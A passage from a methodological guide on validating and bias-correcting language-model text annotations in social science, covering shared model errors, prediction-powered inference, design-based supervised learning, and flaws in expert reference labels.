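The small models' errors were only weakly correlated with those of the leading models (0.07), so a mixed group gives a more demanding check than leading models alone. But a weak model may fail to reproduce a finding just because it labels badly, so it still has to meet the minimum level of agreement with experts.

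### What the effective number does not mean

An n_eff of 1.4 does not mean that one or two models could replace the three. It also does not predict accuracy, since the group with the lowest n_eff in the table has the highest accuracy. The number applies to one set of models on one task and may be quite different on another. Because it is an average, it may not reveal a small group of models that fail together. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in such a group, the average correlation can fall while the majority verdict becomes less reliable.

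More importantly for a large assessment, n_eff does not measure bias. It depends on whether models are wrong about the same documents and takes no account of the direction of their errors. Suppose three models each miss 60 of the 200 uncivil speeches in a collection of 1,000, and no two models miss the same speech. Their errors don't overlap at all, and n_eff is about 3.4, even higher than the number of models. Yet all three report that 14% of speeches are uncivil when the true figure is 20%. (Taking the majority label for each speech would give the correct 20%, but averaging the three findings would not.)

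Models can also make identical errors and still all give the correct share. If three models mislabel the same 100 speeches, 50 in each direction, n_eff is one, but the errors cancel out in each model's total.

The overlap does matter when researchers combine several models' labels in one analysis. If ten models label 100 documents, treating the 1,000 labels as independent observations makes the evidence look far stronger than it is. Hossain and colleagues compared this approach with a test that counts each document once. In up to 28% of their samples, a difference was significant only when they treated every label as independent.

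### Models that agree with each other more than with people

High agreement between models can be mistaken for accuracy. In Mao's astronomy project, a non-expert and a team of professional annotators also labelled 90 of the research questions. Five models agreed only weakly with the professionals, with kappas of 0.17 to 0.26, but the two newest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had a kappa of 0.60 with each other. Judged by agreement between those two models, the labels would have looked about three times as reliable as they did when judged by agreement with the professionals.

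The two sets of human labels also had a kappa of only 0.17 with each other. Mao concludes that the categories were too vague, which is a better explanation than poor labelling by the models. The project therefore shows that two models can apply vague categories in a similar way when people do not, but it doesn't show that the models were wrong.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found the same pattern on tasks with clearer human ratings. They used GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed list of answers. On seven sets of essays, dialogues and other texts, the four models agreed with each other more than with the human ratings. On six of the seven, all four gave lower average ratings than people did. Replacing the three cheaper language models with their developers' stronger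 versions didn't help much, because the stronger models mostly repeated the same errors.

In the most striking case, essays by people learning English, the four models matched the human rating exactly only 13% to 30% of the time. All four rated the essays too low, so a researcher who compared the models would have found consistent evidence that the learners wrote worse than the human raters thought. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions that the written instructions left out.

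A fifth model, Perplexity's Decider, did not follow the pattern of the other four. In one set-up, it matched the human ratings on 51% of the judgements about these essays, about as often as the human raters matched each other. Adding it would have revealed a problem that the other four could not, which is a good reason to check findings with different kinds of models.

Researchers can also look for a shared bias with test items whose correct answer they know in advance. Mao paired each astronomy question with papers that the search had found for a different question, so the correct label was almost always no follow-up. GPT-4.1 still reported some follow-up for 20% of the questions, compared with 74% for the correct pairs. This kind of test measures only one error, but it needs no expert labels and works even if every model makes that error.

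### What a failed check means

If another competent model gives a clearly different result, the researcher can't present the finding as established by the first model's labels. The disagreement doesn't show which model is right. It is unsafe to pick the result that more models give, as the hate speech example shows, or to pick the newest model's result.

Models may disagree because the codebook is vague. Nakamura and colleagues found that their 13 models disagreed most on the texts that also divided human coders, and that clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement among both humans and models. They suggest reading the texts on which models disagree, improving the instructions and then labelling the collection again. If some texts remain ambiguous, they propose reporting a range instead of a single figure. A simple version would report a range of 12% to 20% if the models all label the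 same 12% of speeches uncivil and disagree about another 8%.

Such a range is too narrow if the models agree on wrong labels, and ambiguity does not explain all of their errors. Kohli measured how much people disagreed about each item and found that this accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the models' actual majority accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent voters. Baumann and colleagues found no significant relation between how well human coders agreed on a task and how often models' labels led to wrong conclusions on it. They compared whole tasks, most of which had disputed texts removed, so their result doesn't contradict what Nakamura and colleagues found about individual texts. But researchers shouldn't assume that a failed check is due to ambiguity.

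Experts can find out which model is closer to their own reading by labelling a random sample of the documents on which the models disagree. This is efficient because the whole difference between the two findings comes from those documents. To detect a bias the models share, the experts also need to label a random sample of the documents on which the models agree, because that is where the shared errors are.

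### What a passed check means

If several models give the same result, the researcher can say that the finding does not depend on which of those models is used. For example, a researcher who used four models could report that all four rated the government's speeches as more uncivil than the opposition's. The researcher should not report that the models confirmed a gap of eight points, because they could all be wrong about its size by a similar amount.

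The check is more convincing if the researcher named the models in advance, included models of different kinds and sizes, and would have reported a failure. Agreement between models usually supports the direction of a difference better than its size. In the reading trial, for example, all eight models showed that the programme helped but understated the benefit. But even the direction can be wrong if the models share an error that affects one group more than another.

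When a second model gives the same finding, both models may share an error, and evidence from people can help rule that out. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 models by the correctness of their written answers to legal questions. A second language model, using a different scoring method, produced almost the same ranking. Legal experts who scored answers without knowing which model had written them also produced almost the same ranking, with rank correlations above 0.88. The experts' scores are the stronger evidence because experts are unlikely to share a language model's errors.

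A random sample of expert labels, like the one used to test Model A, would reveal the bias shared by the three models that gave 13%, 14% and 15%, but adding any number of other models could not.

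## How can expert labels be used to correct the result?

Bias-correction methods combine the model's labels for the whole collection with expert labels for a random sample of it. They all treat the expert labels as correct, so the experts' mistakes carry over into the corrected result. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* examines this problem.

The examples below use Models A and B again. Both have labelled a collection of 100,000 speeches, 20% of which are actually uncivil. Model A labels 14% of them uncivil and Model B labels 20%. Experts have labelled 500 speeches drawn at random. To keep the arithmetic simple, the sample mirrors the collection exactly, so it contains 100 uncivil speeches. Model A misses 30 of these and makes no other mistakes, while Model B misses 25 and also labels 25 civil speeches uncivil.

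### Inverting the error rates

The oldest method comes from medicine. Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It uses the model's *sensitivity*, which is another name for recall, and its *specificity*, the proportion of civil speeches that it labels civil:

corrected share = (model's share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

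The formula is the earlier equation for the share a model reports, solved for the true share. Model A has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 1, so its corrected share is 0.14 / 0.70, or 20%. For Model B, the calculation is (0.20 + 0.9375 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.9375 − 1), which is also 20%.

Lee and colleagues recommend this correction for language models that judge other models' answers. Its main advantage is that the expert sample doesn't need the same mix of labels as the collection. If half the speeches in another collection were uncivil and Model A still missed 30% of them, it would label 35% of the collection uncivil, and dividing by 0.70 would give the correct 50%.

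The denominator is Youden's J, so the method becomes unstable when J is small. With a J of 0.09, as Mistral Large had on Gemma 3's biology answers, any error in the numerator becomes about eleven times as large. The formula can also give impossible results, such as a corrected share of −1.8% if Model B labelled 5% of the speeches in a collection uncivil.

### Adding the average difference

A simpler correction skips the error rates and works with the average difference between the expert's label and the model's, counting uncivil as 1 and civil as 0:

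corrected share = model's share in the collection + average of (expert label − model label) in the sample

Model A misses 30 of the 500 speeches, so the average difference is +6 points and the corrected share is 14% + 6%, or 20%. Model B's mistakes cancel out, so its estimate stays at 20%. This correction is the idea behind *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). It works for any pattern of errors, provided the experts label a random sample of the collection itself.

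The corrected figure is uncertain mainly because the average difference comes from only 500 speeches. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its variance, which in the terms used here is

variance = s(1 − s) / documents + (error rate − bias²) / expert labels

where s is the share the model reports. For Model A, the first term is about 0.000001 and the second is 0.0564 / 500, or about 0.00011. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of their sum, or 2.1 percentage points.

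| Estimated share of uncivil speeches | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14% | 20% |
| Inverting the error rates | 20% ± 2.6 points | 20% ± 3.7 points |
| Adding the average difference | 20% ± 2.1 points | 20% ± 2.8 points |
| Adding the average difference, with tuning | 20% ± 2.1 points | 20% ± 2.6 points |
| The 500 expert labels alone | 20% ± 3.5 points | 20% ± 3.5 points |

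Model A agrees more with the experts, but without correction it is the worse choice because its estimate is six points too low. Correction removes the bias of both models and leaves only random error. Model A then becomes the better choice, since it makes fewer mistakes and therefore has less random error. A researcher who plans to correct the result therefore has good reason to pick the model with the highest agreement.

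Agreement is still only a rough guide to precision. A program that labeled every speech civil would agree with the experts 80% of the time, but correcting its output would give a margin of 3.5 points, the same as using the expert labels alone.

Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI is always more precise than inverting the error rates. The older method uses the expert labels only to estimate the two error rates, so it leaves out direct evidence about the share, namely that 100 of 500 randomly chosen speeches were uncivil. With Model B, it does worse than the expert labels alone.

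The tuned version, called PPI++, adjusts how much weight the model's labels receive:

corrected share = experts' share in the sample + λ × (model's share in the collection − model's share in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 discards the model's labels. The best value depends on how closely the model's labels follow the experts'. It is about 0.93 for Model A and 0.68 for Model B. With the best λ, the result is never less precise than one based on the expert labels alone, although the researcher has to estimate λ from the data.

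### Correcting a comparison

Correcting the overall share does not correct a comparison between groups. In one of the earlier examples, 24% of the government's speeches and 16% of the opposition's are uncivil, but Model A misses far more of the opposition's uncivil speeches and reports 22% for the government and 6% for the opposition. Adding six points to both figures leaves the gap at 16 points, twice its true size.

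The researcher has to correct each group with its own expert labels. With 250 labels from each side, the corrections would be about two points for the government and ten for the opposition. The corrected gap would be eight points, give or take 4.1 points. With the expert labels alone, the margin of error would be 7.0 points.

For a linear regression, the same correction is

corrected coefficient = coefficient from model labels in the collection + coefficient from regressing (expert label − model label) on the same variables in the sample

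This reverses the earlier formula from Ludwig and colleagues. In a logistic regression, the correction applies to the equations that the coefficients must satisfy.

### Design-based supervised learning

Basic PPI assumes that every document had the same chance of going to the experts. *Design-based supervised learning* (DSL), which Egami and colleagues introduced for social science, allows the chances to differ as long as the researcher knows them. For example, a researcher could have experts label one in 20 speeches from a small party and one in 500 from a large one.

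DSL begins by training a statistical model on the expert sample to predict the expert's label from the language model's label and other variables, such as party and year. It then replaces the label of every document with a *pseudo-outcome*:

pseudo-outcome = predicted label + (R / π) × (expert label − predicted label)

Here π is the probability that the document was selected for expert labelling, and R is 1 if the experts labelled it and 0 otherwise. The last step is to run the planned analysis on the pseudo-outcomes.

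Suppose Model A labels a speech civil. About 7% of such speeches are really uncivil, so the predicted label is 0.07. If the experts did not label the speech, its pseudo-outcome is also 0.07. If they did, π is 500 / 100,000, so the difference counts 200 times. The pseudo-outcome is about 186 if the experts call the speech uncivil and about −14 if they call it civil. These values make no sense for a single speech, but they average out correctly. R equals 1 with probability π, so R / π is 1 on average, and the average pseudo-outcome is

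predicted label + 1 × (expert label − predicted label) = expert label

The predicted label cancels out, so a poor prediction makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. To keep a document's own expert label from influencing its prediction, DSL splits the data into several parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the other parts.

The method requires that π, the probability that a document is selected for expert labeling, is known and above zero for every document. Speeches added to the collection after the experts' sample was drawn had no chance of selection, so the method can't correct their labels. The researcher would need to have experts label a sample of the new speeches too.

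*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* lists free software for these methods, the *ppi_py* package for Python and the *dsl* package for R. The *dsl* package can also correct an analysis that uses the model's labels as an explanatory variable.

### Choosing which documents the experts label

Once the chances of selection can differ, it makes sense to send the experts the documents that the model probably got wrong, as *confidence-driven inference* does. Baumann and colleagues tested this method by asking each language model to state its confidence in every label. They trained a second program on the expert labels collected so far to predict errors from the model's label and stated confidence. The procedure then selected documents in proportion to their predicted error, with 10% of the selection left to chance. The final estimate weights each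 expert label by its probability of selection and, like PPI++, includes a tuning parameter for how much to rely on the model.

The gain can be large if the model makes most of its mistakes where its confidence is low. Suppose Model A has low confidence on 20% of the speeches, and these contain 90% of its mistakes. The most efficient plan would have experts label about 280 of the low-confidence speeches and 220 of the others. The margin of error would fall from 2.1 points to 1.4. If the model's confidence were unrelated to its mistakes, the same plan would widen the margin to 2.6.

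The main danger is a mistake that the program makes with high confidence. If experts label 500 of 100,000 speeches and 10% of the selection is random, a speech that the program labels with high confidence could have as little as a 1 in 2,000 chance of being selected. If the experts then found a mistake in its label, that speech would count as 2,000 speeches and move the estimate by two percentage points.

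### When corrections fail

Inverting error rates fails when the model's error rates differ between the documents used to measure them and the documents being studied. Suppose a researcher measures Model A's sensitivity as 70% on recent speeches and applies that figure to older ones, where the incivility is subtler and the model misses half of it. If 20% of the older speeches are uncivil, Model A labels 10% as uncivil, and the corrected share is 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%.

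This kind of correction can make a comparison less accurate. In the example with the two parties, Model A's overall sensitivity is 0.70, but it finds 92% of the government's uncivil speeches and only 38% of the opposition's. Dividing both reported shares by 0.70 gives 31.4% for the government and 8.6% for the opposition. The corrected gap is almost 23 points, which is further from the true gap of 8 points than the uncorrected gap of 16.

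Fiedler found the same problem in simulations and in real data. In one simulation, a judge had a J of 0.3 on one model's answers and 0.6 on another's. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates produced more bias than leaving them uncorrected. In the real biology comparison, a correction with shared error rates still ranked the more accurate model lower, and the interval for the difference excluded zero.

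Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model or group before sharing error rates between them. In biology, J differed between the two models by 0.29 with one judge and 0.35 with the other, which is clearly too much to justify sharing error rates. In mathematics, the differences were 0.12 and 0.03, and both intervals included zero, though that doesn't prove the error rates are equal.

PPI fails when the expert sample is not random and the researcher treats it as if it were. In a sample of 250 civil and 250 uncivil speeches, Model A would miss 75 of the uncivil ones. The average difference would be +15 points, and the corrected share would be 29% instead of 20%. Weighting the speeches to account for their chances of selection corrects this only if those chances are known. Weighting cannot help if the experts skip the ambiguous speeches and the model makes most of its mistakes on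 those.

Even a random sample can include too few speeches from a small group. If a minor party gave 2% of the speeches, only about ten of the 500 expert-labeled speeches would be from that party. If Model A mislabels 6% of the party's speeches, there is a 54% chance that it makes no mistakes on those ten. The researcher would then estimate a correction of zero, and the usual formula would give a confidence interval that is far too narrow. It would be better to have experts label more of that party's speeches and weight them accordingly.

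The correction is also too small if the researcher uses the same labels to choose the model and to correct its estimate. In the earlier example of ten models that all had a bias of −6 points, correcting with the same labels would give an average estimate of 17.4% instead of 20%. The correction should therefore use only the test part of the sample.

### How many expert labels can a model save?

With tuned PPI, 500 expert labels plus Model A's labels are as precise as about 1,400 expert labels alone. With Model B, they are worth about 940. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for yes-or-no labels and random sampling, no unbiased method can do better than the tuned version. The most it can multiply the value of the expert labels is

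1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the model's labels and the experts'. This limit is 2.9 for Model A and 1.9 for Model B. Having the model label more documents can't raise it. With ten million speeches instead of 100,000, the margin for Model A would still be 2.1 points.

Dorner and colleagues then consider a language model that judges another model's answers. They prove that if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the other model's answers, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. This condition usually holds when a new model is better than any available judge.

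For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge is right about 90% of its answers. The judge is most useful if it rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and 500 expert labels combined with the judge's labels give the same precision as 900 expert labels alone. If the judge instead accepts as many wrong answers as it rejects right ones, its estimate is unbiased, but ρ² is only 0.20 and the 500 labels give the precision of about 620.

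The same proof applies to labelling documents, where the model is compared with a program that gives every document the more common label. If 20% of speeches are uncivil, a model must be more than 80% accurate to have any chance of more than doubling the value of the expert labels. If 3% are uncivil, it must be more than 97% accurate. Model A is well above 80% and reduces the number of expert labels needed by well over half. Model B is also above 80%, but falls just short of doubling the value of the expert labels.

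Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on existing tests of language models, with judges that included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. When the judge gave a yes-or-no verdict, the gain was below a factor of two, and often well below, in every case except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Judges that gave a probability instead did slightly better. The limit does not apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, because a judge can then be more accurate than the model it evaluates.

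### Do corrections work on real data?

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared DSL and PPI on four datasets in which every text already had a human label. The texts included product reviews, short biographies and German tweets. The labels to be corrected came from DeepSeek v3, Phi-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and BERT, an older and much smaller language model.

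For each dataset, they ran a logistic regression with four explanatory variables on all the human labels. They then tried to recover its coefficients from the language model's labels and a random subset of the human labels, repeating each test 250 times. They measured error by combining bias and random variation.

On average, both methods came closer to the full result than the human subset alone did, and DSL usually came closer than PPI. But DSL was less consistent, and on a dataset about misinformation it did worse than both PPI and the human subset alone at every sample size. The models' agreement with the human labels did not predict this result, and Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues could not explain it. They used at least 200 human labels in every test because the methods became unstable with fewer.

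Baumann and colleagues tested whether corrections lead to the right conclusions, using the same tasks and hypotheses as in their main study. Replacing some of a model's labels with human ones, without any other correction, still produced false effects for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses with no real difference. Confidence-driven inference reduced this rate to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and DSL also reduced it considerably.

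However, the corrected analyses missed real effects more often than the uncorrected mixture, by up to 60 percentage points. The example with the two parties shows why. Without correction, Model A's labels give a precise but wrong gap of 16 points, with a margin of 0.4. With 50 expert labels from each party, the corrected gap is eight points, with a margin of 9.2. This estimate is right on average, but it would fail to reach significance about 60% of the time. The correction still helps, because the 100 expert labels alone would miss the gap about 83% of the time.

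In Baumann and colleagues' tests, the corrections did not have this advantage over expert labels alone. Analysing 1,000 human labels without the language model reduced the overall risk of a wrong conclusion to about 20%, lower on average than with any correction. Their datasets had at most 10,000 texts, and the human labels could cover as much as 70% of a dataset, which left little for the model's labels to add. A correction may do better in a collection of half a million documents. Their result is still a good reason to also calculate the estimate from the expert labels alone and check that the correction has narrowed the interval.

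Yang (2025), summarising a study of political science data with Wang, Zhou and Xu, reports that DSL needs 600 to 1,000 or more expert labels before the reduction in bias is worth the loss of precision. One can check this figure for a simple share. Correction lowers the expected squared error once the number of expert labels exceeds

(error rate − bias²) / bias²

For a model with a bias of one percentage point, this gives about 600 labels if the model is 94% accurate and 1,000 if it is 90% accurate. The reported range is therefore plausible for models with a small bias. With a bias of two points, the numbers drop to about 150 and 250. For Model A, which has a bias of six points, 16 labels would be enough. Comparing two groups of equal size takes about four times as many labels for a bias of the same size.

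The range is therefore not a general minimum. A researcher can't know in advance which case applies, because the bias is unknown until experts have labelled a sample. Correction can also be worthwhile with fewer labels than the formula suggests, because only a corrected confidence interval accounts for the model's errors.

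## What if the expert labels are wrong themselves?

Researchers use expert labels to choose a model, test it for bias and correct its results, so any errors in those labels affect all three steps. Cheng and colleagues distinguish a model's agreement with the truth, which nobody can observe, from its agreement with the human reference labels. The two can differ because experts make random mistakes, share a bias, or label texts that have more than one reasonable reading.

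### Random mistakes

Suppose experts mislabel 5% of speeches at random. Even a perfect model would then agree with them only 95% of the time. If a model's mistakes are unrelated to the experts' mistakes,

agreement = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q

where a is the model's true accuracy and q is the experts' error rate. Model A's agreement falls from 94% to 89.6% and Model B's from 90% to 86%. Model A still comes first, although its smaller lead takes more labels to establish.

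Mistakes in the labels affect the corrected result more, because random mistakes may not cancel out. If 200 of 1,000 speeches are uncivil, the experts will mislabel about 10 uncivil speeches and 40 civil ones, because there are more civil speeches. They will put the share of uncivil speeches at 23%, and a correction will also bring any model's estimate to about 23%. A true gap of eight points between two parties will shrink to 7.2.

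Having several experts label each speech helps a great deal. If three experts err independently, their majority label is wrong on only 0.7% of speeches, and the corrected share is 20.4%.

Random mistakes also matter when the label is an explanatory variable. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* examines how features of television advertisements, such as whether an ad tells a story, relate to an outcome. Corrections based on human ratings pull the estimated effect towards the true effect multiplied by the ratings' *reliability*, which is the share of the variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between the ads. If two raters err independently and equally often, the reliability equals the correlation between their ratings. With a reliability of 0.7, a true effect of 1.0 comes out at 0.7, however many ads the raters score.

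### A lean that experts share

Averaging several experts' labels doesn't help if they all err in the same direction. Suppose 40 of the 200 uncivil speeches are sarcastic and the experts take all 40 literally, so they label only 160 speeches uncivil. Model C labels the 40 sarcastic speeches correctly and mislabels 30 other speeches. Model D mislabels the same 40 speeches as the experts, plus 50 others. For each model, half of the other mistakes are civil speeches labelled uncivil, and half are uncivil speeches labelled civil.

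| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on the 40 sarcastic speeches | 0 | 40 |
| Other mistakes | 30 | 50 |
| True accuracy | 97% | 91% |
| Agreement with the experts | 93% | 95% |
| Estimated share of uncivil speeches | 20% | 16% |
| Share after correction with expert labels | 16% | 16% |

Model D agrees with the experts more than Model C does, although it makes three times as many mistakes. A bias test would also favour Model D, because its share of incivility matches the experts' 16%, while Model C seems to overstate incivility by four percentage points. Using the expert labels to correct the results then changes Model C's accurate 20% to 16%. More expert labels would only make these wrong conclusions look more certain.

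A shared bias can also distort comparisons. Suppose the true shares are 24% for the government and 16% for the opposition, with 500 speeches each. If the experts miss 40 sarcastic speeches, 30 of them from the opposition, their labels give 22% and 10%, a gap of 12 points instead of eight. Using those labels to correct the model's estimate for each party separately would reproduce the 12-point gap.

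High agreement among the experts doesn't rule out such a lean. Cheng and colleagues found that agreement was 0.1 to 0.4 higher among experts than among crowd workers, which is a good reason to prefer experts. But experts with the same training may make the same mistakes. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, relied on six annotators, all living in Germany and most of them white. The paper acknowledges that a more diverse panel might have given different labels, and that scoring models against the majority label disadvantages those with a different threshold for hate speech.

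Having experts recheck the speeches on which they disagree with the chosen model catches many random mistakes, but it can miss a bias they share with the model. Model D agrees with the experts on the 40 sarcastic speeches, so they would never revisit those speeches if they checked only Model D's disagreements. It is better to check the disagreements of several models, including those that were not chosen, along with a random sample of the speeches on which all the models agree with the experts. The reviewers should include people who did not write the original labels.

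### Texts with more than one reasonable reading

Experts can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. Nakamura and colleagues recruited five political scientists to label texts in their own fields, 20 from each of two studies. The experts agreed 93% of the time on texts where language models mostly agreed, but only 60% of the time on texts that divided the models. The sample is small, but the result suggests that expertise isn't enough to settle many of the cases that divide models.

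Suppose 10% of speeches are clearly uncivil, 70% are clearly civil, and six in ten experts would call each of the remaining 20% uncivil. One model labels all of these contested speeches uncivil and another labels them all civil. If both label the clear speeches correctly, the first will agree with a randomly chosen expert 92% of the time and the second 88%. Choosing the first model for its higher agreement gives an estimate that 30% of speeches are uncivil, compared with 10% for the second. If only four in ten experts on another panel saw the contested speeches as uncivil, the second model would have the higher agreement.

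Correction gives both models the same result, but that result depends on how the researcher combines the experts' views. If one randomly chosen expert labels each speech, the corrected share of uncivil speeches is 22%. If the majority of a large panel decides each label, it is 30%. Neither figure is wrong, because the first measures the average share of "uncivil" votes and the second measures the share of speeches that most experts call uncivil.

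A better definition is often the first remedy. Halterman and Keith (2026) warn in *What is a protest anyway?* that researchers who use language models are tempted to skip this step, because a model will label texts as "protest" even if nobody has decided what counts as one. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for a task about an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Krippendorff's alpha among the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models came to agree with the humans almost as well as the humans agreed with each other. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

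### Should humans remain the standard?

Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023) argue that researchers must always check a language model's labels against human ones. They had GPT-4 repeat 27 labelling tasks from published social science and found that its performance depended heavily on the dataset and the type of task. They expect checks to remain necessary as models improve, because poor prompts, unusual texts and difficult concepts will still cause errors.

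The best evidence that a model can be more accurate than experts comes from tasks where the right answer is known independently of any coder. In *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders* (Törnberg, 2024), GPT-4 identified politicians' parties from their tweets more accurately than expert coders did. Elsewhere, Törnberg wrote that human coding can't be "treated as an unquestioned gold standard". Pangakis and Wolken (2024) reply in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that such results may not extend to other datasets and tasks. A politician's party is also unusual in that anyone can look it up, while no similar record exists for incivility.

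In *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, Bisbee and Spirling (2025) still require a "gold standard" sample to check a model's errors, but they allow a leading language model, instead of people, to label it. The title of their 2026 working paper, *What to do when humans are no longer the gold standard*, goes further. Using a leading model's labels as the standard makes sense if that model is more accurate than the available coders. But a researcher needs other evidence of that accuracy, and the leading model must not share the errors of the model it is checking.

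Nakamura and colleagues argue that neither human nor model labels should automatically take precedence. Recent models agree with attentive people about as often as people agree with each other, and they have trouble with the same texts, so Nakamura and colleagues see little reason to prefer human labels on quality alone. However, similar rates of agreement can't rule out a bias that people and models share.

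Models have a clearer advantage when the aim is to estimate what a group thinks on average. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026), language models estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic. The correct percentage came from asking at least 50 members of each group. For women, a single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's answers.

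This is a lower bar than it sounds. If 60% of a group finds a comment toxic, the average answer of four randomly chosen members will typically be off by about 24 percentage points, so a model can match them while being quite inaccurate. Amin and colleagues express the condition for beating a single member as

model's bias² + model's variance < variance of opinion within the group

Averaging over many comments reduces the random error in human ratings, but not a model's consistent bias. If a different, randomly chosen member of the group rates each of 1,000 comments, the standard error of the average is at most 1.6 points. If a model overestimates the toxicity of every comment by five points, its average is still five points too high. The advantage Amin and colleagues found therefore applies to judging individual comments with few human labels, and it may disappear in the overall result of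 a large assessment.

The advantage is also limited on individual items. On a separate set of chatbot conversations, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B made larger errors for more specific groups and, generally, for less common racial groups. Turning on a model's reasoning mode sometimes made its estimates worse, mainly because the model applied a rule about toxicity instead of estimating what people would say. People were also better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Even in this study, the members of each group defined the correct answer.

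Researchers also worry that models mostly reflect the views of majority groups. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) found little sign of this with GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Annotators' gender, race and education made only a small difference to whether a model agreed with them, and the favoured group changed from one dataset to another. Disagreement among the annotators mattered far more. However, these results are averages over a few broad groups, and a model can still represent a group poorly on a particular task, as the newer models that failed the replacement test for Latino raters show.

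### A second rater

One way to deal with random mistakes is to have a second person rate the same items independently. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* uses the second rating as an *instrumental variable*, a measure that helps separate real differences in the first rating from its errors. In its simplest form,

estimated effect = covariance of outcome and second rating / covariance of the two ratings

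Suppose each rating has a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.7, and the true effect is 1.0. The outcome's covariance with the second rating is 0.7, because errors in the rating are unrelated to the outcome. The covariance of the two ratings is also 0.7, because their errors are unrelated to each other. Dividing the first covariance by the second gives the correct effect of 1.0.

Whether human or model labels look better can depend on the method. In an earlier version of *(Mis)Measuring the Drivers of Ad Performance*, Overgoor, Knight and Bart (2025) treated human labels as the standard and reported that model labels could give significant effects in the opposite direction. The later version, based on 10,489 ads, allows for errors in both human and model labels. It finds that uncorrected model labels sometimes give effects closer to the reliability-adjusted estimate than human labels do,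 particularly for features on which human raters often disagree.

The result depends on the raters' errors being independent. If their ratings correlate at 0.8, but 0.1 of that comes from shared mistakes, the estimated effect is 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88, of the true effect. The researcher would see only the higher correlation, which looks like better reliability. The second rating must also be related to the outcome only through the feature it measures, which might not be true if the rater knew which ads had succeeded. If both raters score every ad one point too high, the estimated effect is still correct but the average score is too high, and the method cannot detect this.

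Yes-or-no labels add another problem because their errors are related to the truth. A mistake can only lower the label of an uncivil speech and only raise the label of a civil one. Egami and Shin (2026) explain in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that the usual instrumental-variable assumptions therefore suit categories badly. If each rater mislabels 5% of speeches in each class, the simple formula above overestimates the effect by about 11%.

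Egami and Shin propose a different method, which needs at least three imperfect sets of labels and no expert labels. If three labellers make errors independently, a researcher can estimate how accurate each one is from the pattern of agreement among them. Because language models share errors on difficult texts, the method requires errors to be independent only among texts with similar measured features, such as length, difficulty and a numerical summary of their content. With more than three sets of labels, a researcher can partly test this assumption. But if every model labels the same 40 speeches by their literal meaning, the mistake can't be detected from the labels, and the method will count those speeches as civil.

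*When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) obtains repeated measures by splitting the data at random and having a language model produce a separate measure from each part. This can remove errors caused by the particular texts in each part, but not a bias that the model introduces into both measures.

### Rebuilding the text from its label

In *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (2026), Hansen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, proposes a test for cases with no reliable human labels. The test is based on the idea that a good label should help a model write something similar to the original text.

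The model labels a passage, for example as negative. It then writes about 100 new passages with that label, following a short description of the original's topic, style and length. A second program measures how similar in meaning the new passages are to the original. The label fails if the similarity is lower than one would expect for a passage the model had written from that label.

Two other checks must succeed first. When the model labels the new passages it wrote, it must recover the intended label (at least 90% of the time in Hansen's tests). Passages written from different labels must also differ clearly in meaning. These checks catch a model that writes negative passages regardless of the label.

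Hansen tried the test with Claude 4.5 Sonnet on sentences from financial news that several people had labelled positive, neutral or negative. Where the human annotators had all agreed, the test accepted 82% of the model's labels, and 92% matched the human ones. Where they had often disagreed, the test accepted 68% and 65% matched. Whenever the model and the humans differed, the humans had chosen "neutral", but the test accepted about half of the model's "positive" labels in these cases. Hansen thinks many of these sentences could affect share prices, so the humans may have used "neutral" when unsure, but acknowledges that the data doesn't show which method is right.

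The test can't detect errors in labelling and writing that offset each other. Hansen considers this very unlikely, because both would have to go wrong in exactly opposite ways. It seems more likely if the model's definition of the concept differs from the researcher's. A model that classes all blunt speech as uncivil would label blunt speeches uncivil and write blunt speeches when asked for uncivil ones. It could pass every check while measuring bluntness. The test therefore shows that a model uses a label consistently, but not that its definition matches the researcher's.

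It also rejects some sensible labels, and it won't work for hate speech if the model refuses to write any. Dropping the passages that fail could introduce a new bias, since those passages may differ from the rest.

### Keeping the disagreement

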